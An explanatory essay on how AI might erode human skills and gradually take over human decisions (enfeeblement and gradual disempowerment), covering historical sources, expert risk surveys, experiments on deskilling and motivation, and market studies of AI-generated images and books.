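# How AI could weaken human skill and take over human decisions: the arguments and the evidence

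## What the two scenarios claim and where they come from

Enfeeblement is the state of a society that can no longer run itself without machines. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for a slow catastrophe in which no machine attacks anyone. People would lose their agency, meaning their practical ability to form aims, act on them, and change the arrangements they live under. The fear is older than the computer, and it combines two distinct scenarios. In the first, people stop doing what machines do better and forget how to do it. In the second, people hand one decision after another to machines until they cannot regain control of them.

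### The steps of each scenario

The skill-loss scenario runs as follows.

1. A machine's output beats what a person can do alone, or comes close to it for much less effort.
2. The person turns to the machine. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading: using an outside aid to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself.
3. The person stops attempting the task unaided, since the attempt would be slower and visibly worse.
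4. Without practice the skill fades, which is deskilling. A beginner who has had the machine from the start never acquires the skill at all, which is never-skilling.
5. The distance between person and machine has now grown, even if the machine has not improved, and the person has still less reason to try.

Because the fifth step feeds back into the third, some writers suspect there is a tipping point, where skill is so low or reliance so high that the process continues by itself towards a worse, lasting state.

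The handover scenario starts from an equally ordinary choice.

1. Someone gives a decision to an AI system because it decides better, faster or more cheaply, and keeps the ability to take the decision back. This is delegation.
2. The system does well. The people who check it find little to correct, and check less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when it is wrong, pushes the same way.
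3. What remains is nominal oversight: a person formally approves the machine's decisions but does not in fact judge them.
4. Other decisions follow, in this organisation and in its competitors, and other work comes to rely on the machine's speed.
5. Delegation has become handover. People no longer shape the outcome in practice, though nobody ever chose that result.
6. The change is irreversible, meaning that no means people would realistically have could restore the earlier state. Costly or slow to restore would not count.

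Anyone who has let a phone choose their route will recognize the early steps in both lists. There is less evidence for the later steps, and the sixth step of the handover is the hardest to establish.

The two scenarios are connected because the skill people lose is the one they need to supervise the machine or replace it. Suppose a bank gives its credit officers software that predicts defaults better than they do. The officers still sign every loan, but after some years those who used to judge a file from scratch have retired, and their successors have only ever read the software's predictions. The bank would need someone who can judge a loan without the software, either to check it when the bank suspects an error or to take over if the bank switches it off. If people lost skills but kept making the decisions, the loss would be mostly a private matter, like the decline of mental arithmetic.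 A handover of decisions would be easier to undo if people who could still do the work were available.

A critic can challenge this link because supervising a task often takes less skill than doing it. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who won, and the bank can count how many borrowers default. This objection is strong when results are quick and clear, but weak for decisions whose quality becomes apparent only after twenty years, or never.

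This is different from unemployment. The credit officers have lost the skill even though they keep their jobs and salaries, while a worker whose employer replaces her with a machine may be as capable as ever. An income from the state would help that worker, but it would not restore the skill the bank has lost.

Enfeeblement is also different from a takeover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause. Misuse risks come from people using AI to do harm, misalignment risks from AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, and systemic risks from the way AI becomes part of economies and institutions. They place enfeeblement among the systemic risks that build up gradually, and stress that no single system has to behave badly. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave the society-wide version its current name, gradual disempowerment,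 the thesis that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps.

The scenario can arise even if AI systems do exactly what people ask. Good performance speeds it up, because people who use an unreliable system have to stay in practice. Each request can be sensible and carried out correctly, while the combined result is something nobody requested. One reply is that a system that served people's real interests would make them practise, as a good teacher does. That may be right, but customers would have to prefer such a system to one that simply follows their instructions.

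### The idea before modern AI

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. He described machines as a new form of life that evolves quickly because people keep improving it. He expected machines to become masters who would look after humans roughly as humans look after horses and cattle. They would gain this position without rebelling, because people tend them every day and profit by it. Butler proposed destroying all machines at once, and added that if his readers found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but it contains the irreversibility claim and that claim's usual weakness, since people can be unwilling to give up a useful thing and still be able to.

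Butler says little about lost skill, but E. M. Forster made it central to his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). His characters live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, air and conversation. The technicians know their own parts of it better each year, but nobody understands the whole. When faults appear, people complain and then get used to them. The apparatus that repairs the Machine has also begun to fail, and nobody can fix it. Eventually the Machine stops and the inhabitants die.

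Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), treated the worry as an engineering problem. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he pointed out that machines can act faster than people can follow. A person may have the right to intervene but not get the information they need until the action is over. Wiener concluded that the people who build such a machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it, and writers on misalignment have quoted him ever since. His remark about speed matters more for the handover scenario, because it implies that oversight could fail even if the overseers have lost no skill.

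The fullest early statement of the handover scenario comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured many more with home-made bombs. The *Washington Post* printed the manifesto in 1995. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage from it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. He thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had no practical choice but to accept their decisions, without people giving up power on purpose or machines seizing it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better. Eventually the system would become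 too complicated for humans to run, and by then turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy condemned Kaczynski as a murderer but thought the argument needed an answer.

But Kaczynski goes from "machines decide better" to "nobody can switch them off" without explaining why people would fail to keep a fallback. Engineers normally keep one for critical systems.

### Bainbridge's argument about the human fallback

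Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why it is hard to keep people as a fallback. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate because they regard the human operator as slow and unreliable. They then leave that operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

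Hand skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Knowledge also fades, because people recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She was describing never-skilling decades before the term was used. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

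She cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. When the designer installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a human can, the operator cannot check its decisions step by step and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which is close to nominal oversight. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the most spending on training.

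Bainbridge did not think any of this was inevitable. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. Her argument applies only where a person remains responsible for stepping in, though later writers sometimes extend it further. If a second machine could do that job reliably, the plant would be safe even if its staff had lost their skills. Her paper supplies the reason Kaczynski left out. When automation works well, the people meant to take over get little practice and lose the ability to do so, and maintaining their skills costs money during the years when nobody seems to need them.

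Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, revived this concern in the debate about AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), calling it enfeeblement. He argued that civilisation has survived because every generation had to learn how to run it, and that machines able to run it instead remove the practical need to learn. He saw the remedy as more cultural than technical. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika listed enfeeblement among catastrophic risks in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In their version, which combines the two scenarios, know-how erodes as people delegate important functions, and humanity loses the ability to govern itself.

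### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Butler and Kaczynski started from the supposition that machines could do better work than people, which is now true of a good deal of office work. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, says that over a billion people use conversational AI every week and that it affects work such as writing, programming, legal analysis and medical diagnosis. Developers are also moving towards agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Its estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026),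 its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about as far as its tests can reliably measure. A system still fails half the time at tasks of its estimated length, and the UN panel counts factual accuracy and complex projects with many steps among AI's weak points. But a worker deciding whether to do a task by hand weighs an imperfect machine against an afternoon of her own effort.

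### How experts and official bodies rate the risk

Official assessments now treat human autonomy as a subject of its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of general-purpose AI, with over 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The works it cites on autonomy include several reviews and experiments on automation bias, among them studies of accountability and of national security decisions, and a study of AI tools, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. These works are respectable evidence for the early steps, but they concern individuals and the tools they use, which is far from showing that a society could become unable to take its decisions back.

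Large companies mention the same early steps. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, the software company Salesforce warns about users who trust AI outputs without critical analysis. Another statement in the survey lists psychological and physical harm, lost productivity, and customers abandoning the product as possible results of overreliance.

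The United Nations panel is more open about what nobody knows. Its chapter on autonomy deals mostly with language and culture, children, and companion chatbots. The members write that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. They also list AI's effect on human autonomy as a gap in the evidence, because studies so far look at single points in time and miss how effects accumulate. Both scenarios are claims about change over time, so this is the evidence they need. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof may arrive too late to act on. That is a fair point about irreversible harms, though the same reasoning would also justify many fears that never come true.

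*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a numerical estimate. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. The study took place between September and November 2025, with 272 experts, and covered 24 risks. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", defined as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their lives or become "cognitively enfeebled". Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk. Raters divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion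 dollars, or a global collapse of democracy.

Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest mean severity, which scored from 3.44 to 3.49, so its own mean was 3.44 or lower. The raters still gave it, like each of the other 23 risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Across the study, Saeri and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. The written comments on loss of agency suggest that this is partly because experts had different harms in mind. One expert, who was thinking of gradual disempowerment, gave catastrophe 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with precautions. Another, who was thinking of suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, gave 10 per cent to the level below.

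The survey's design also suits sudden harms better than slow ones. Its five-year horizon is short for a process that may need a generation of beginners to grow up without a skill. The severity scale covers deaths, money, rights, privacy and several other harms, but not lost competence. Saeri and colleagues concede that raters may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. They also warn that the results may be biased the other way, because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most, and because domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. A middling score in this survey is therefore weak evidence for or against the scenario.

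The survey also splits the scenario into separate risks, which the experts ranked very differently. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came twentieth of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. "Competitive dynamics" shared the highest severity score, but its definition covers developers and states racing to build and deploy AI, not ordinary firms that adopt it under pressure from rivals. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because the next five years might be the only time when people can do much to avoid the worst cases, and expected people to neglect the risk during that time. The same expert feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that it could not "just turn it off", a fear very close to the passage that Joy quoted in 2000.

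## Why people stop doing work they could do imperfectly themselves

If a society became unable to switch off its machines, it would have got there through choices that seemed trivial at the time. For example, someone who needs to write a letter or draw a picture can do it imperfectly herself or have a machine do it.

### The choice as a comparison

Her choice compares two sums. Let V be the value to her of the result she would produce alone, E the effort it would cost her, and P the value of the practice she would get. On the machine's side, Vm is the value of its result, and Em is the effort and expense of using it, including the time she spends checking what comes out. She does the work herself only if

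V − E + P > Vm − Em

Moving the terms around gives

P > (Vm − V) + (E − Em)

so the practice has to be worth more than the machine's lead in quality plus the effort it saves.

In an invented example, a woman with passable Spanish has to write to a landlord in Madrid. Writing the letter herself would take 25 points of effort and give her a letter worth 40 points and practice worth 5, for a net value of 20. Using AI would take 3 points of effort and give her a letter worth 45, for a net value of 42. She would write the letter herself only if the practice were worth more than 27 points. Even if the AI's letter were clumsy and worth only 32, its net value would be 29, still more than 20. The AI does not have to write better than she does, as long as the effort it saves outweighs the quality and practice she loses.

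People seem to want AI mostly to save effort. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano. Of these, 63 per cent named speed as a key reason for using AI, and more than half chose "makes things easier". Fewer than 30 per cent used it for tasks they could not complete alone, for better grades or for better work.

Better AI raises Vm and lowers Em, but it can also change V, P and E, the terms on the person's own side. V falls if readers get used to fluent machine letters and start to find hers awkward. P falls if she expects to have the machine for the rest of her life, because practice helps only when she later works alone or has to judge somebody else's work. E may rise if unaided work starts to feel harder than it used to, and there is some experimental evidence that it does.

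The practice term is also easy to leave out altogether. *The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains this by timing: each hand-off saves time at once, but the loss shows only when the tool is unavailable. Handing off one letter also doesn't make anyone's Spanish noticeably worse, so P is close to zero for any single task even when it is large for a thousand of them. At work, the employer who wants the task done today may not be the one who benefits from the practice. A bank that lets its junior credit officers judge files by hand pays for their slowness now, and some of them will take the skill to another bank.

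The tasks that people hand over first are often good ones to practise on, because a beginner's mistakes in them would do little harm. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* mentions a study by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University in which users defaulted to AI for routine or low-stakes work. Handing over any one of these tasks is reasonable, since the AI's mistakes would do little harm either.

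Leaving P out is an error when a person will need the skill later or when other people are counting on her to have it. But someone who will never write to a Spanish landlord again loses nothing by leaving it out, and people have dropped plenty of skills that nobody now misses.

### The illustrators' experiment

People more often work with AI than do a whole task alone or hand it over entirely. They decide when to stop by repeatedly judging whether the next improvement is worth the effort. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI changes that judgment.

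In an experiment in China from 7 August to 12 September 2024, 219 professional and student artists each drew two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. All of them drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 artists had free access to Tiamat, a program that produces images from written descriptions, after half an hour of instruction and practice. The other 51, a randomly chosen control group, drew without it again. Participants earned 100 yuan plus a chance of a prize, and the best picture in each round won 10,000 yuan. Their average age was about 23, and only around a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design.

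The artists recorded their work on video, and the researchers took a still every 15 minutes. Twelve experts rated the stills and the finished pictures from 0 to 100. At least five of them rated each image, and none knew who had made it or whether AI was involved. The researchers could plot quality against time from the 146 usable recordings.

AI improved the artists' pictures early on, but the pictures also stopped getting better sooner. Artists who used the tool reached an average of 53 points within 15 minutes, a level that had taken them 60 minutes in their first picture. By the end of the first hour with AI, the gain per 15 minutes was indistinguishable from zero, whereas pictures made without it kept improving measurably until about the two-hour mark. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the final difference in scores with and without AI was small enough that it could have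 been due to chance.

Access to the tool led artists to stop earlier, cutting their working time by an average of 24 minutes compared with the control group. Most people had worked close to the time limit in the first round, but in the second a new cluster of artists finished at around 60 minutes, where the AI curve goes flat. Of the group with access, 77 per cent spent less time on their second picture than on their first. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small and statistically insignificant gain. Quality fell for 36 per cent, and most of these people (30 of the 36 percentage points) had also cut their time.

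An invented example shows how a tool that is at least as good at every moment can lead to a worse picture. Suppose an artist's work would reach these scores:

| Minutes worked | Score without AI | Gain | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 53 | 23 | 68 | 8 |
| 90 | 65 | 12 | 72 | 4 |
| 120 | 73 | 8 | 75 | 3 |
| 150 | 78 | 5 | 78 | 3 |

With or without AI, she stops when the next half hour would add fewer than 5 points. Without AI, she works to the end and finishes at 78. With AI, she stops after 60 minutes, because the next half hour would add only 4 points, and finishes at 68.

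The outcome depends on how many points she wants for another half hour of work. If 3 were enough, she would finish at 78 with or without AI. If she wanted at least 15, she would stop at 53 without AI and at 60 with it. In this example AI helps the artist in a hurry, makes no difference to the perfectionist and lowers the result of the conscientious artist between them. The experiment gave a hint of the first effect, since the artists who had drawn worst without AI gained most from it, but the differences between skill levels were not significant.

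The title "Worse motivation" is slightly misleading. Chen and colleagues tested how artists decide to stop and found that a 10-point drop in the last quarter-hour's gain raised the chance of stopping by 3 percentage points, in both groups and both rounds. They conclude that the artists applied the same stopping rule to a different curve of gains. That is mostly convincing, but their regressions also put the chance of stopping after a quarter-hour with no gain at about 17 per cent with AI access, against 10 per cent for the same group's first picture. The estimate is imprecise. If the difference is real, something besides the flat curve led people to stop, perhaps satisfaction with a picture that already looked finished.

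Some of the 36 per cent would have done worse the second time even without AI, because scores vary from one picture to the next. In the control group, an artist's two scores had a correlation of only 0.43. The figure also covers everyone with access to the tool, about a fifth of whom never used it. Comparison with the control group does support the joint pattern, in which less time and lower quality go together more with AI than without it.

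Chen and colleagues think the flattening is mathematically inevitable, because if excellent work takes as long as ever, a faster start must mean slower progress afterwards. The reasoning is valid, but whether excellent work takes as long as ever depends on the tool. A program that let an artist correct a hand or move a figure as easily as it produced the first draft would shorten the later work too, and give her more reason to continue. An experiment with one image generator from 2024 cannot show how today's tools behave.

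Among artists who used AI, the correlation between the first score and the second dropped to 0.13. Chen and colleagues suggest that technique mattered less because the tool was doing the drawing. An artist who notices this has less reason to keep improving her technique.

### When stopping early makes sense

These artists may have been sensible to stop. HKU Bulletin's *Artists’ Dilemma* (2026), an article in the magazine of the university where three of the four researchers work, describes stopping after an hour as a rational trade-off. In the invented example, an artist can spend 150 minutes on one picture that scores 78, or make two that score 68 each and have half an hour left. For somebody illustrating a slide presentation, the two pictures are clearly better.

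The reply holds when three things are true. The saved time must go to something worth more than the lost quality. The person who decides to stop must bear the loss or at least answer to whoever does. And she must not need the practice, either because she keeps up the skill elsewhere or because she can do without it. A working illustrator with a deadline may meet all three. An art student fails the last one, since drawing was the point of the exercise. A doctor who stops checking a machine's report when it looks good enough may fail the second.

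Gong told HKU Bulletin that AI is not going to help people get the best output and encourages them to settle for "good enough". In her own data, however, the share of high-quality pictures rose with AI and the share of poor ones fell. *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes the production of a picture book with 15 illustrations, in which AI cut production time by 85 per cent and 235 hours were deliberately put back into finishing by hand. It is a single project, but it shows that people can keep working even when extra effort brings little improvement, if the work has to be excellent and somebody sets time aside for it.

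### What people do when the machine is gone

The illustrators could use the tool until they finished, but the skill-loss scenario also requires that people who have used a machine become less willing to try without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

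In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant running on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant for the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout. Pay did not depend on correct answers, wrong answers carried no penalty, and anyone could skip a problem by pressing a button. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that a person chose not to try.

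This trial was flawed because its exclusion rule filtered the two groups unequally. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group.

The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by basing the exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did at the start, without help. Participants then worked on 11 problems with or without the assistant and three final ones alone. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the opening problems and disappeared when the assistant did. The third trial tested reading comprehension. Its 201 participants answered one opening question, five with or without the assistant and three alone, all in the style of the SAT, the American college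 entrance test. In this trial, the researchers also counted an answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time.

The results on the last three problems, after exclusions, were these:

| Trial | Group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305 people) | Had AI earlier | 57% | 20% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial (585 people) | Had AI earlier | 71% | 10% |
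| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | Had AI earlier | 76% | 8% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three trials, and each difference was statistically significant. The evidence on giving up is weaker, because in the second trial, which was the largest and fixed the flaw, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. That result is the closest to a failed replication in this line of research, and it comes from the same team.

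The control group had just done a dozen fractions by hand and the AI group had not, so missing practice, rather than a lost will to try, could explain much of the gap in scores. The skip rate is a better measure of willingness to try, although people also skip problems they cannot do. Skipped problems count as unsolved. Going by the table, they make up roughly half of the gap in each trial, and wrong answers make up the rest.

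Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that using a machine changes how hard people expect a task to feel. After a machine has finished several problems in seconds, a problem that takes two minutes seems slow and laborious, although it is no harder than before. The person's estimate of E has gone up. If each use of the machine raises that estimate a little more, the next use becomes more attractive, which is one way that reliance and skill loss could reinforce each other. The second explanation is that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do, and so underestimate V. Both are plausible, but Liu and colleagues report no measure of how hard the problems felt or how well people judged their own ability.

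How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI.

But people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints, and those who did may have been keener from the start. The groups had scored about equally on the opening problems, which is some reassurance, though three easy problems cannot reveal small differences in ability. The remaining 12 per cent said they had ignored the assistant, which made their experience much like the control group's, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems against the control group's 77. They were probably better at fractions or cared more to begin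 with, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

*Skinner's AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the whole effect depends on an artificial set-up in which the experimenters provide an assistant already loaded with the answers, then take it away in the middle of the task. Ordinary tools are less reliable, and people do not usually lose them without notice. The post also says that the researchers concealed the removal. This is only partly right, because the instructions told participants that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, though participants did not know when. Annoyance could still explain some of the skipping. The control group's sidebar also disappeared, but the comparison is poor because losing three solutions they had already seen is a smaller loss than losing an assistant that answers everything.

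Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect would last until the next day, since each session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. They nevertheless present the trials as support for gradual disempowerment. Three problems at the end of an online task that paid the same for a skip as for a correct answer are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Another experiment had less worrying results. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by counting discs, some with AI help, and then played without it. The help improved their play while they had it but gave no reliable advantage afterwards. Players who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone, while those who often explained their reasoning as they played did better alone. The task was different, so this does not refute the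 fraction trials, but it fits the suspicion that how people use the assistant matters more than whether they have one.

### Motivation after working with AI

In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring the wish to work unaided. According to Fortune (2025), 3,500 participants did ordinary office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it. After the switch, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. People who worked unaided throughout showed smaller changes.

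This study measured feelings directly, which the fraction trials did not, and its results fit the idea that unaided work feels worse by comparison with what came just before. But it covers only a single switch from one short task to another. Nobody appears to have published an independent attempt to repeat it, so the percentages deserve less confidence than the sample size suggests.

Related studies with weaker designs found similar results. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people who use AI regularly to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a seven-point scale, 201 Americans rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.93 on average for the work they made alone and 4.08 for the work they made with AI. For 250 people in Britain, the figures were 4.81 and 4.21. But people choose when to use AI. If they use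 it for tasks they already have little interest in, such as writing a birthday card, then low motivation leads to AI use and not the reverse.

In an experiment published by Brookings, with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, participants put in less effort and found the work less meaningful when they believed that AI had done the creative part and left them to review it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that writers saved time with AI but could end up less satisfied, and with worse work, if they were passive at the early creative stage. The best writers may lose most from being passive then. A Chinese digital artist interviewed for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) said, "I have no meaning anymore", and gave as the reason that AI could do everything.

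Research on students often finds that AI increases motivation rather than reduces it. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 per cent of respondents said AI had increased their motivation to learn, and 13 per cent said it had reduced it. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* compared two groups of children at one primary school and found that those whose reading activity included AI became more interested in reading for its own sake. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites language courses of 8 to 12 weeks in which motivation also rose.

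Some of this evidence is weak, because students who like a tool may overrate it, and the primary school's pupils were not randomly assigned. But both sets of findings can be true, because the student surveys and course studies mostly measured how people feel about learning while the AI is helping, whereas Wu and colleagues asked how people felt about the next task without it. A tutor that explains a hard passage can make reading more attractive, while a program that writes an email for someone gives them no practice, so the next email is still a chore.

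The comparison at the start of this section also counted effort only as a reason not to do the work oneself, but effort is sometimes part of the reward. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) discusses what psychologists call the effort paradox: people avoid effort when they can, yet value a meal they cooked or a shelf they assembled more because of the work it took. For such tasks, E partly counts in favour of doing the work oneself, so a better machine may not change the decision. This gives some protection to cooking, drawing and playing the piano, but much less to judging loan applications, which few people would do for pleasure.

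## What happens to creative work when machines can also make it

In the experiments on motivation, people changed their behaviour because they had used AI. In creative work, AI could also discourage people who never use it, because they might lose customers to it or find that nobody believes they work without it. Refusing to use AI would then not be enough to keep a person in practice.

People make creative work for pay, for recognition or for its own sake, and many have more than one of these motives. AI might weaken these motives by filling the market with cheap work, leaving audiences unsure who made what, or making works more alike.

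### Competition for buyers and attention

Some of the best evidence comes from a large marketplace for stock images, which businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the marketplace began letting artists sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept AI out of some markets, such as those for images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the open markets with the closed ones, before and after the change. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both kinds of market, such as a general rise in demand for images. The platform charges the same for every image, so price cuts cannot explain the results either.

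The newest figures appear in an abstract for a talk by Goldberg in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). Total sales rose by 82 per cent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent, production of those images fell by 15 per cent, and the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29 per cent. The 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on data and method. Both versions report that the market grew and that artists without AI lost ground.

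The average quality of images made without AI rose by 2 per cent, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones. Some may have been beginners, who need to sell mediocre pictures while they learn to make better ones. But artists who leave one marketplace can sell elsewhere, so the figures don't show how many gave up.

Books that contain AI text usually don't disclose it. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers and other genre novels released since January 2023. The software attributed more than 25 per cent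 of the text to AI in a fifth of the novels. None of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

Those books sold worse than average, earning 11 per cent of the revenue in the first 90 days after release. But their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, they made up 31 per cent of new entrants to the top 25 in their genres.

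Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. As older titles accumulate, each selling a few copies, revenue per title would fall even without AI. A better test is what books earned within 90 days of release. Between the releases of 2023 and those of 2025, that figure fell in six of eight genres. It fell in seven for books with no detected AI text, so weak AI books pulling down the average are not the only cause. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where earnings per book without detected AI text rose by 35 per cent. AI competition would produce this pattern, but changes in readers' tastes could too.

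Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reached a milder conclusion from a broader sample of Amazon's e-books. In a revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they report that authors who were active before these tools arrived now release more books, and that their output without AI has held steady. The two findings are compatible, since an author can write as many books as ever and earn less from each. Readers have also gained, though perhaps not much. In the first version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from the book market, beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. In a later version, they put the gain in 2025 at 7 per cent.

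People make stock images and genre novels largely to sell them, but Pixiv, a Japanese website for manga- and anime-style art, also attracts many amateurs. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened there after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. The program could draw single pictures but was poor at keeping a character consistent from panel to panel, so Kim and colleagues used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators. A month after the launch, AI accounted for about 22 per cent of new illustrations and 4 per cent of new comics.

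Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists. Among those who linked to a page where they earned money, the drop was 14.3 per cent. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Uploads fell most among illustrators whose favourite subjects, such as Pokémon, were also popular with AI users, which suggests that they were reacting to competition and not just to bad news about AI. If comic artists cut back as well, the true fall was larger. Comics may since have lost their protection from AI, because newer programs are better at drawing the same character repeatedly.

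An earlier study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), found much less harm to established artists. After an image generator leaked online, the average price on a Chinese platform for commissioned art fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and existing artists kept most of the market. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders. The results may differ because a customer who commissions a picture chooses the artist, whereas someone searching for a stock photograph will take any that fits.

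### People who start because of AI

Newcomers account for much of the growth in these markets. On the stock-image platform, the total number of active artists rose by 47 per cent, although the number working without AI fell. In the 2025 version of their work, Goldberg and Lam found that entry grew most in small markets, where AI made it cheaper to supply unusual subjects. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 per cent of existing creators adopted AI as a main tool, so most of the AI pictures must have come from newcomers.

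It is harder to say whether these people are learning to make things. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who entered after the new tools appeared produced mostly low-quality work, but they measured quality by how many people rated a book, which is closer to popularity. A few newcomers and converts do very well. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies.

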